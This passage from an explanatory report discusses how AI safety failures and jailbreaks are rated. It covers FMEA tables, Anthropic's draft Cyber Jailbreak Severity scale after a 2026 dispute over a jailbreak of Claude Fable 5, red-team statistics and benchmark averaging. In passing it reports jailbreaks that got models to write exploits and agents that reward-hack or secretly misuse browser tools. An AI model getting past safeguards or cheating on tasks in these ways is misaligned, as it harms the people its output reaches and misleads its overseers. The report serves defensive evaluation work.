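| Dangerous, occasional, easy to detect | 9 | 4 | 2 | 72 | High |
| Minor, frequent, hard to detect | 3 | 7 | 10 | 210 | Low |

The tables may also reduce the workload. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, generated 10,000 random combinations of ratings. Action Priority rated 3,199 of them High, while 5,141 had a product of at least 100, the cut-off for action in this comparison. The saving disappears if a company also acts on Medium ratings. Real failures aren't spread evenly over the scales, so a factory's own figures could differ.

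The most severe failures don't always get the highest rating. A failure with severity 10 and occurrence 2 is High if the checks would probably miss it, Medium if they are moderately good, and Low if they are better than that. Any failure with an occurrence of 1 is Low, even one that could kill and that no check would detect. Quality Digest explains that an occurrence of 1 is only for failures that the design makes physically impossible. A chatbot that refuses most requests for weapons help doesn't meet that standard.

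A real improvement can also leave the Action Priority unchanged. Quality Digest applies the tables to a factory where workers sometimes misplaced a part in a drill press. The factory added about $25 worth of wiring that stopped the drill unless the part was in position, and the errors disappeared. The detection rating fell from 8 to 2, which would have cut the old product from 448 to 112, but the Action Priority stayed High because severity and occurrence hadn't changed. A developer who adds an output filter to a chatbot could get the same result, since the filter catches harmful answers without making the model produce fewer of them.

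### Aviation's two conditions for catastrophe

Aviation regulators require any failure that could destroy an aircraft to be extremely improbable, which in practice means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. They also require that no single fault be able to cause such a failure. The US guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), recommends backups, such as a second engine, that keep the aircraft working after any single failure. It also says that designers usually need to combine two or more design principles of this kind.

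The ban on single faults protects against mistakes in the probability estimate. Suppose two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both systems at once, such as a fire, the chance rises to about one in 10 million, which is 100 times the limit.

Hidden faults create a similar danger, because a backup that has already failed offers no protection. The term for this case in the aircraft system safety rule (Federal Register, 2024) is "catastrophic single latent failure plus one".

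This approach avoids the endless pursuit of zero. Once a catastrophic failure meets both conditions, engineers can turn to lesser ones.

A red team can't confirm that a chatbot's failure rate is as low as one in a billion. It would need about 3 billion attempts without a failure to be 95% confident. Attackers also choose their prompts deliberately, whereas engine parts fail more or less at random. The ban on single faults is much easier to test. The team can switch off the input filter and see whether the model still refuses, then restore the filter and test it with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. It should also look for a single jailbreak that defeats both, the equivalent of the fire.

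### Red Hat's ratings for AI models

Red Hat, a company that sells open-source software to businesses, rates security flaws in its AI models on four levels:

| Level | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Critical | Easily read, change or delete other users' data, or act with their privileges, without any action by a user |
| Important | The same, but only if a user does something |
| Moderate | Make the model unavailable, or steal other users' data from it |
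| Low | Poison the model through fine-tuning so that it gives wrong or malicious output |

The rating doesn't depend on the current threat level, so it stays the same if someone publishes a working attack. This keeps ratings stable and prevents a developer from arguing that a flaw is minor because nobody has exploited it yet. But someone who relies on the rating alone won't know when a flaw becomes urgent. SSVC includes a question about exploitation for this reason.

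Red Hat doesn't treat harmful content as a security vulnerability, so the weapons help (A), the biased hiring advice (C) and the insulting replies (D) would get no rating. The private-data leak (B) could be Critical if the attacker "reads" other users' data or Moderate if the attacker "steals" it from the model, and the definitions don't clearly distinguish the two. Poisoning is Low whatever the model does, even if it recommends drug doses.

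### Moving a finding across a boundary

Differences within a tier don't affect the verdict, so people who want a different verdict argue about the boundaries. Suppose A's owner persuades the graders that the weapons help is "advanced" rather than "expert-level", and A's severity drops from 5 to 4. Under the three-tier rule for A to D, A's verdict changes from hold to release with conditions.

The Ivanti flaw led to a dispute of this kind. Ivanti said that the reported attacks had hit only honeypots, decoy machines that researchers set up to attract attackers. CISA's 2022 definition of active exploitation requires reliable evidence of use "in the wild", but doesn't specify whether an attack on a decoy counts. According to SC Media, the Shadowserver Foundation, a security non-profit, had found 19 vulnerable machines on the public internet, two of which already had backdoors. Unless those two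 were also decoys, the listing was justified.

Rewriting the definition of the top tier can move many findings at once. In CISA's 2022 guide, physical harm reaches the highest level only if multiple deaths are likely or a physical system is probably lost or destroyed. A flaw likely to kill one person could therefore end up a level lower, alongside injuries. A developer could also reserve the top tier for answers that enable an attack "on their own", which would exclude almost every answer about weapons, since an attacker always needs materials too. Developers who write their own capability thresholds can change how findings are classified in the same way.

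Definitions also change for honest reasons. The 2026 directive reduced SSVC's three answers about exploitation to two, so a flaw with a public demonstration but no listing now gets the same answer to that question as one with no known attack. Verma and Hindman note that a demonstration still counts indirectly, as evidence that attackers can automate the exploit. Relyence's software lets companies customise the Action Priority levels, which they could do for honest or dishonest reasons.

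Written anchors, which describe concretely what earns each rating, make such changes easier to spot. The car industry's handbook links ratings to the type of safeguard. In its tables for manufacturing, a safeguard that depends on workers' care can't earn an occurrence rating below 2, and inspection by people can't earn a detection rating below 6, so an owner can't get below those limits by promising that staff will be careful. Anchors don't guarantee agreement, though. The SSVC analysts had agreed on written descriptions and still differed about safety.

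Independent grading helps because independent graders have less to gain from the result. CISA decides what enters the catalogue, and it kept the flaw listed despite Ivanti's objection, which appears in the entry. A developer could assign grading to people who aren't responsible for the release date, and have two of them rate each top-tier candidate separately.

Recording the reasons for a decision lets others check it later. In the SSVC pilot, analysts wrote down the evidence for every answer, and if they changed an answer after the discussion, the original stayed on file. CISA asks analysts to date their answers about exploitation because the facts change. Its 2022 guide has no "unknown" option, so analysts make the most reasonable assumption they can based on past events. For a new AI capability, there may be no past events, and analysts should then record that their answer is a guess.

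In the Action Priority system, a High rating requires either an improvement or a documented explanation of why the existing safeguards are good enough. If the person who wants to release the product also writes and approves that explanation, the rating hardly restricts the release decision.

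## How are AI jailbreaks rated for severity?

In June 2026, a disagreement about one jailbreak took a leading AI model off the market for more than two weeks. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that Amazon researchers allegedly found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. On 30 June, after the controls were lifted, the company announced that Fable 5 would return.

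### What the two sides disagreed about

Resilient Cyber describes the government's concern as national security, because a jailbreak that makes a leading model produce offensive cyber tools could give those tools to people who would misuse them. Anthropic described the reported bypass as a borderline case that involved routine defensive work. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models could reproduce the same demonstrations, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and even Claude Haiku 4.5.

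These accounts are compatible because the government judged what the model did, while Anthropic judged what an attacker would gain from it. Someone who can already get the same exploit from Haiku 4.5 gains very little by jailbreaking Fable 5.

Anthropic's comparison covers only the demonstrations in the report, but an attacker could use the same technique for harder tasks. If the technique also worked on tasks that only Fable 5 could do, Haiku's success on the easy ones would be poor evidence that the jailbreak was harmless.

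Anthropic treated the technique as real and trained an improved classifier to stop it. The classifier is a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation verified. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying, and the block rate doesn't measure how much a successful attempt would matter.

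Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, also claimed to have broken Fable 5, using tricks that included lookalike characters and fictional stories. There was no agreed way to judge whether this was more or less severe than what Amazon had found. Anthropic itself concluded that the AI industry has no consistent way to evaluate and respond to jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026).

In June 2026, the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof, extending Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, so more jailbreaks are certain to follow. The proof doesn't establish how harmful those jailbreaks can be or how hard they are to find, so developers still need a way to tell the serious ones from the trivial ones.

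### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale in the first days of July. It is working on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing programme, so the company whose researchers reported the jailbreak is helping to write the scale. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (None or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes:

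| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Nothing new (0, and scoring stops) | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4) |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability (0) | Many different tasks |
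| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeping it secret (0) | Already public, or almost as easy to get |

The rater adds up the four scores, and the sum determines the initial level. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic gives the top level, CJS-4, to a prompt that circulates openly and switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack. An SQL injection that common tutorials already teach gets CJS-0. (SQL injection means slipping database commands into an input field.)

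Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak scores high on capability gain and low on ease if it takes a patient prompt-writer two days to get working but then lets the model find flaws that leading security experts would miss. A one-line prompt that produces attack code a beginner could write scores low on capability gain and high on ease.

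The quality of the output also affects capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model reports 100 vulnerabilities in a program, of which three are real. A novice would still need an expert to check the list and find those three. Anthropic lowers the score in such cases.

Breadth on Anthropic's scale counts the tasks that one technique unlocks, so a jailbreak gets no extra breadth points for working on every chatbot on the market. The score in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, by contrast, also rises as a technique defeats more companies' models.

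The scale does not score success rate separately. Resilient Cyber reproduces an earlier wording of the criteria, in which needing many retries lowers the ease score. But that score is meant to measure human effort, and a script can retry without any. Raters could therefore reasonably disagree about a jailbreak that works once in 500 attempts, scoring it low if they count attempts and high if they count hours of work.

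### Why zero capability gain stops the scoring

The CJS calculation is a sum, but a jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other three axes. Without this rule, a prompt that only repeats what is in every textbook would still score points if it were well known and worked instantly.

The gate also fits the arithmetic. Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores suits a scale like this if every point, on any axis, multiplies the risk by the same factor k:

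risk = c × k^(sum of the points)

Here c is a constant. If k is 2, a jailbreak with two more points carries four times the risk, whichever axes the points come from. Adding points therefore multiplies the risk, as it did for ratings in which each step means "ten times as much".

If attackers gain nothing from a jailbreak, its real risk is zero, however famous it is. Multiplying the axes would give zero, but this formula still gives a positive number, because zero points on an axis only means multiplying by 1. The gate corrects this by setting the result to zero when attackers gain nothing. The other axes don't need a gate, since a narrow or secret jailbreak can still do some harm.

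This assumes that a point of discoverability changes the risk about as much as a point of capability gain. Anthropic calls its scale logarithmic only "in spirit", and the draft contains no measurements showing that the steps are equal. The phrase "several times more serious" is also imprecise. If each level is three times as serious as the one below, one CJS-4 jailbreak is as bad as 27 at CJS-1. If the factor is ten, it is as bad as 1,000 of them. A team with forty Low findings can't use the scale to decide whether they are together as serious as one Critical finding.

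The gate also separates severity from a count of successful attacks. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse some harmless requests, because a wide safety margin catches more of the harmful ones. A jailbreak that gets one of these harmless requests answered has beaten the classifier, so it would count toward an attack success rate, but it should score zero on the CJS scale.

A jailbreak can defeat a safeguard that Anthropic wants and still be rated CJS-0. For example, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block until the company can better restrict access to trusted users. But a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to write an exploit adds no capability if weaker models can already write the same one. The demonstrations in the Amazon report would probably rate CJS-0 or close to it, because Anthropic found in tests that Haiku 4.5 could reproduce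 them.

Anthropic, the company at the centre of the dispute, has thus proposed a scale whose first step, the capability-gain score, builds in its own comparison with weaker models. The comparison may still be valid, but a government official who rejected it in June would object to the score for the same reason, and a shared scale would only show more precisely where they disagreed.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

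Anthropic illustrates the role of capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on a huge number of servers. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model into finding it.

Two of its three examples are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell at the time. In those two, the jailbreak is severe because it gives an attacker an extraordinary capability. The third example is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell. The model does the same thing in all three examples, but in the third the capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

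The example below uses invented scores and cut-offs, not Anthropic's, to show how the gate and the sum interact. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, and that CJS-1 starts at 1 point, CJS-2 at 5, CJS-3 at 9 and CJS-4 at 13.

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds Log4Shell in 2021, technique secret | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 | CJS-2 |
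| Finds Log4Shell in 2021, technique public | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 11 | CJS-3 |
| Finds Log4Shell today, technique public | 0 | – | – | – | – | CJS-0 |
| Helps slightly with many attacks, technique public | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 | CJS-4 |

Breadth is zero in 2021 because the technique works on a single vulnerability. The sum therefore rates a secret way to find one of the worst software flaws in years as Medium, two levels below a public prompt that helps slightly with many attacks. Every weighted sum allows this kind of compensation, where high scores on some factors offset low scores on others. The gate doesn't prevent it because it only removes jailbreaks with no capability gain.

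If a rater lowered the capability gain in the last row by a single point, from 1 to 0, the jailbreak would drop from Critical to Informational. The drop might be smaller with other cut-offs, but anyone who wants a low rating still has most to gain by arguing that attackers could already do the same thing elsewhere.

### Judgement can raise the level but not lower it

The level that comes from the sum is a floor. Raters may raise it if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't go below it. Anthropic gives three examples of good reasons to raise it:

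- the jailbreak produces a single output that is dangerous enough to need a response, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software
- the developer has no fix available in the near term
- the jailbreak can combine with other open findings to cause much worse harm

The secret Log4Shell technique is an obvious case for the first of these. A rater could raise it from CJS-2 to CJS-4 without scoring it as broad or public. This protects rare, severe findings better than a plain sum does, but only if raters use it, because the draft never requires an increase. A stricter rule would set a minimum of CJS-3 for any jailbreak with a capability gain of 4.

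The ban on lowering the level addresses a familiar complaint about CVSS, that companies argue scores down below the Critical threshold. But the four axis scores are also judgements, so a developer who can't lower the final level can still try to lower the scores that produce it.

The gate is unclear when jailbreaks are used together. Suppose one jailbreak reveals only which internal tools an AI agent has, which helps nobody on its own, while another lets an attacker use those tools. The first has no capability gain, so scoring stops at CJS-0. The rule about combinations suggests that a rater could then raise the score, but the instruction to stop suggests otherwise. Microsoft's red team has encountered cases like this, so scoring the two jailbreaks together would be safer.

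The floor also doesn't last, because capability gain depends on the tools available at the time of assessment. A new assessment can therefore give a lower level, as it does for Log4Shell. A developer who takes six months to assess a jailbreak may get a lower rating only because other companies' models have improved.

### When the technique is a secret

Discoverability has the same weakness here as in DREAD, since one forum post can take a jailbreak from the lowest score to the highest.

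Anthropic's definition also gives two conflicting scores for one common case, an easy-to-find technique that a researcher reports privately. A technique so easy to find that it "might as well be public" gets full marks, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Full marks seem more sensible here, because the researcher's silence won't stop others from finding the technique.

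If a severity rating counts discoverability, a researcher who reports a jailbreak privately gets a lower rating for it than one who publishes it, and perhaps a slower response. This is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, because a public jailbreak is more urgent, but less so for judging how badly the safeguards failed, which is the same either way. A developer could serve both purposes by reporting the severity level with and without discoverability.

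### A baseline that keeps moving

Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools is right for some decisions. If the baseline were fixed at November 2021, a jailbreak that finds the Log4Shell vulnerability would always be rated severe, and developers would spend time blocking something every free scanner can do. This would also hurt defenders, who use the same models to find and repair flaws. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to Fable 5's classifiers, which are meant to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find and to allow the rest.

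Scores for capability gain can miss a cumulative increase in what attackers can do, because the baseline includes existing AI models. Suppose public tools let a novice complete 10% of the tasks in a network attack, and ten developers then release models one after another. If jailbreaking each new model raises the share by five percentage points, a novice can complete 60% of the tasks once the tenth model is jailbroken. Yet each jailbreak could get a low score because it added only five points to what attackers already had.

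The baseline also depends on how well other companies protect their models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5's safeguards held in FAR.AI's July test but Grok 4.5's were easy to break. If a jailbroken Grok counts as a tool that attackers already have, a jailbreak of Fable 5 is rated less severe. Each company could cite the others' weak safeguards in this way, and safeguards across the industry could get worse without anyone recording a severe jailbreak.

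(FAR.AI's result doesn't settle the June dispute. It tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had improved the classifier, and it looked for jailbreaks that work on most harmful requests in an area, so a narrow technique would not have counted.)

The industry knew about the problem before the dispute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common practices across companies. Companies could, for example, report two capability gains, one over today's tools and one over the tools available on a fixed date. Each of the ten jailbreaks in the example would then show a small gain over current tools, while the gain over the fixed-date tools would grow from five points for the first jailbreak to fifty for the last.

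### Findings A to D on the CJS scale

The scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, but a team could use its structure for the four invented findings. The gate would remove the biased hiring advice (C) and the insulting replies (D), because neither gives an attacker a new capability, and keep the weapons help (A) and the private-data leak (B). This is a better start than the strict reading of CVSS, under which the weapons help and the insults both scored zero.

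Subtracting 1 from the earlier ratings turns them into scores from 0 to 4. A's severity of 5 becomes a capability gain of 4, and its exploitability of 2 becomes an ease of 1. B gets 3 for capability gain and 2 for ease. Adding the scores gives both a total of 5, so they end up at the same level if their techniques are equally broad and equally discoverable. With the invented cut-offs above and no points for breadth or discoverability, that level is Medium, and the model is held only if someone uses the right to raise A's level.

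The borrowed scale doesn't account for failures like C. Biased hiring advice can deprive people of jobs even when no attacker is involved, so "Informational" would be a strange label for it. A team that uses a jailbreak scale in its release decision needs a separate rating for failures that harm people in ordinary use.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

Ferreira reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating that grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes: capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization.

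The Frontier Model Forum had previously concentrated on rating models. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that every member has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The frameworks set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs extra safeguards if it could enable serious harm without them. A jailbreak rating describes how badly those safeguards have failed, which a threshold can't do. The two are connected because a jailbreak can't give attackers more capability than the model has.

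An industry standard also depends on which companies belong to the industry body. The announcements listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* name Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, but not xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's test, or any of the Chinese developers whose models people can download and run without safeguards. Testers could still use a shared scale to rate jailbreaks of those models, but the developers would not have committed to acting on the ratings.

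### What CVSS's critics would change

Resilient Cyber calls Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation but expects them to repeat some of CVSS's mistakes. Its main objection is that they don't account for where the model is running. The same jailbreak has different consequences in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems. The article predicts that most customers won't adjust the ratings to their own systems, just as most don't with CVSS.

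How much a model's tools and permissions matter depends on the attack. A criminal who wants exploit code can use a jailbroken model directly and run the code elsewhere, so the model's tools make little difference. When a jailbreak turns a company's own agent against it, the agent's permissions may matter more than all four axes of the CJS scale. The scale suits the first case, which also worried the government in June.

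The CJS scale has no axis for whether attackers are using a jailbreak, but experience with software vulnerabilities suggests it should matter. Resilient Cyber reports that companies using EPSS, which forecasts exploitation, can cover the same risk as CVSS-based strategies with an eighth of the repair work. A developer that hosts its own model can search its traffic for a jailbreak technique, which the maker of a downloaded program usually can't do. Finding the technique ten times in a week would be a better reason to fix it quickly than a high discoverability score.

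The draft also reports no test of whether different raters give the same jailbreak the same severity level. Experience with CVSS and SSVC suggests that they often won't. Capability gain may be harder to rate than anything in those systems, because the rater has to know what every other widely available tool can do. Anthropic and a government institute could test agreement by scoring the same twenty jailbreaks separately and comparing the results before either knows what depends on them.

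### Who should own the scale?

A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low ratings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that labs already dispute severity with outside researchers and set their own timetables for fixes. A company could use a low CJS level as a credible justification for both.

Resilient Cyber would therefore move the scale to an outside organisation, and considers OWASP's AIVSS project the most natural choice. The article's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. The founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so the move would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it. It would still be a real change, because the developers would work alongside representatives of NIST, the NSA and CISA instead of writing the scale among themselves.

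AIVSS would also need new axes to rate jailbreaks. It adds points for what an agent can do, but none for what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools. The opposite risk, according to Resilient Cyber, is that every lab and regulator ends up with its own scale. A government could then rate a jailbreak Critical while the developer rates it Informational, which is roughly how the two sides differed in June.

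Who owns the scale matters less than who controls the individual ratings. FIRST maintains CVSS, but vendors still score their own flaws, and CISA and curl disagreed about one score, not the formula. For jailbreaks, it is most worth having someone other than the developer score capability gain, because a zero there ends the assessment. Quartz reports that Anthropic will give designated government partners more early access to future models that materially advance capabilities. Those partners could then run the comparison with weaker models themselves, instead of relying on the developer's tests after a dispute has begun.

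## How can good test results hide a rare severe failure?

Jailbreak scales, like the other rules so far, rate failures that somebody has already found. Good test results can hide a severe failure before any of these rules apply. The test may never trigger the failure, or its few cases may barely change an average that includes thousands of good answers. The test prompts may also differ so much from real use that the measured rate is a poor guide to what will happen after release.

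### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails with probability p on each independent probe, the chance of a clean test of n probes is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were above the bound, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Probes without a failure | Upper bound on the rate | Failures in 10 million conversations at that rate |
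|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

A test of 1,000 probes has a 99% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations. In 10 million comparable conversations, that failure would happen about 100 times. A red team would need about 300,000 probes without a failure to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

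Even these bounds are optimistic. If the 1,000 probes are really 50 scripts with 20 rewordings each, and all rewordings of a script get the same result, the team has only 50 independent probes and a bound of about 6%. Judging errors also raise the bound. The automated judging in FAR.AI's leaderboard missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. For 1,000 clean results, that miss rate raises the bound from 0.3% to 0.39%.

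Asking again can also turn a refusal into harmful help, as Nguyen and colleagues found with Llama 2-7B. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help on 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave harmful help at least once on 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

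Some of that increase could come from the AI judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, it would raise at least one false alarm for 63% of the requests. The judge seems much more accurate than that on Olmo's answers, because Olmo's figure is too low for the judge to have wrongly flagged more than about one in 50,000 of them on average. It may do worse on other models' answers.

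### One bad category in a good average

Suppose a team tests a chatbot with 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories:

| Category | Failures | Prompts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| The other eleven together | 11 | 11,000 | 0.1% |
| All twelve | 71 | 12,000 | 0.59% |

The team can truthfully report that 99.4% of answers were safe, although the model helps with one weapons request in 17.

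Pooling has a similar effect on findings A to D. With equal numbers of attempts at each, the overall success rate is 23.8%. If the weapons help (A) became three times as frequent, the overall rate would rise to 23.9%.

A pooled score can also hide failures in a small category. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, includes five safety benchmarks that range from 100 to 58,492 prompts. If all the prompts were pooled, the largest benchmark, which covers social bias, would carry 59% of the weight. The smallest contains requests that nearly everyone would consider harmful, but a model that failed all 100 would lose only a tenth of a percentage point.

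Averaging category scores instead of item scores keeps larger categories from counting more, but high scores in some categories can still offset a low score in another. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) covered ten safety domains, and the best model had a mean score of 86.2%. A model could reach that mean by scoring about 96% in nine domains and zero in the tenth.

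Some scoring systems use a harmonic mean, which gives low scores more influence. HiveTrace, which ranks filters for AI systems, says this keeps easy test sets from hiding a poor result. The method works when one score is close to zero, but it changes almost nothing when all the scores are high, as safety scores often are. For the twelve categories above, the ordinary mean is 99.41% and the harmonic mean is 99.38%.

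### A test rate is not a deployment rate

The failure rate in use depends on how often each kind of conversation occurs:

rate in use = sum of (share of conversations × failure rate for that kind)

Suppose a chatbot fails in 4% of jailbreak attempts and 0.01% of ordinary conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 is a jailbreak attempt. A red team that tries only jailbreaks reports a 4% failure rate, but the rate across all conversations is 0.014%. In 10 million conversations, jailbreak attempts cause about 400 failures and ordinary conversations about 1,000. The red team's figure is almost 300 times the overall rate, and its tests missed the ordinary conversations where most failures occur.

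OpenAI has tried to measure, before releasing a model, how often it will misbehave in use. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same grader on real traffic to check the predictions. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

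For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 92% of the time. OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The way these prompts were selected may be part of the reason, because prompts that made an old model misbehave reveal little about its successor's new weaknesses.

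For GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions were only about as good overall as those from a simpler method, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better mostly in categories where something had changed, which matter most for a release decision.

Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", which AlgeriaTech, a news site, describes as the model secretly using browser tools as a calculator. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to mismatches between the simulated environment and the real one, such as poorly simulated tools. With a perfectly simulated environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

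The method can miss rare severe failures in two ways. Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, and a failure at that rate would still occur about 300 times in 10 million conversations. They also excluded business accounts, API traffic and Temporary Chats, even though someone who wants help with a weapon has good reason to use a Temporary Chat.

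### AILuminate's grades

Published safety grades differ in how much they average. AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, gives chatbots a single overall grade that is meant to help non-experts answer questions such as "Should I release this system?" Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe how it works. The official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 in each of 12 hazard categories, and an automated evaluator counts the answers that break the rules. The grades are:

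| Grade | Share of violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more |

To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores.

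The overall grade pools all 12,000 answers, so a violation about sexual content counts the same as one about weapons. If the reference system failed on 1.2% of all prompts and 1% of weapons prompts, the invented chatbot above, with its 0.59% overall rate, would be graded Very Good overall but Poor on weapons. Even an Excellent system could have all 12 of its permitted violations in the weapons category, which would be a 1.2% failure rate in that category.

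MLCommons also publishes a separate grade for each hazard, which would expose the problem. A developer who uses the benchmark to decide whether to release a model should therefore set a minimum grade for the most serious hazards as well as a minimum overall grade.

Most hazard grades are relative, so they can also hide a high failure rate. If the reference system failed on 5% of weapons prompts, a chatbot that failed on 6% would get a grade of Good. The one absolute grade, Excellent, is hard to confirm for a single hazard. A system with no violations in 1,000 prompts has an upper bound of 0.3% on its violation rate, three times the limit for the grade.

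The prompts also represent only two kinds of user, those who ask directly and those who know simple tricks such as posing as a safety researcher. Ghosh and colleagues state that an expert who adapted attacks to one model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers. In a preliminary study for the project, the company PRISM Eval used software that repeatedly improved its prompts, raising their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

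### An index, separate rates and a tree

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines five evaluations into one score. The score averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on refusals. Counting harmless requests is reasonable, since otherwise a model that refused everything would come first.

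But it makes the index compensatory, meaning a high score on one measure can offset a low score on the other. Suppose refusals count twice as much as harmless answers in an ordinary weighted mean. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones scores 97.7. So does a model that refuses 97% and answers 99%, although it lets through three times as many harmful requests. Artificial Analysis also charts the refusal rate separately, and that rate is more useful for decisions about severe misuse.

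The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as offensive hacking and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy for now, so the private-data leak (B) and the biased hiring advice (C) would not affect the score. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without safety filters and proprietary models through their developers' own services. A company that adds a filter to an open model could therefore have a safer product than the score suggests.

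Gray Swan's tracker gives each model separate results for chemical misuse, biological misuse and reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%, and readers can see this difference whatever the models' results on weapons. An average of the misuse and reward-hacking rates would have no clear meaning, because the misuse rates give the chance that one attack succeeds, while the reward-hacking rate is the share of ordinary tasks on which an agent cheats.

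Each rate is still an average within its own hazard. The reward-hacking figure is the mean of 25 scenarios, and an agent that always cheated in two of them and never in the other 23 would also score 8.0%. A hospital whose billing system resembled one of those two scenarios would care mainly about the agent's cheating rate in that scenario.

CoRIx, a measurement tool from NIST, produces a tree of results instead of one score. Each branch summarises the branches below it, and the summary can be an average, a maximum, a chart or text. In NIST's worked example for bias, field testing gets 0.454 and red teaming gets 0.838. The result for bias is the maximum, 0.838; an average would have been 0.646. NIST's slides then show bias next to three other dimensions without combining the four.

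Taking the maximum preserves a report of failure only if the lower levels have not already filtered it out. In the same example, three field testers answer a question with 0, 0 and 1. The tool takes the median, which is 0, so the answer from the one tester who noticed something does not affect the higher levels. With 1,000 testers, 499 could report a severe failure without changing the median. The tree does keep the individual answers, so a reader who checks the lowest level can still find them.

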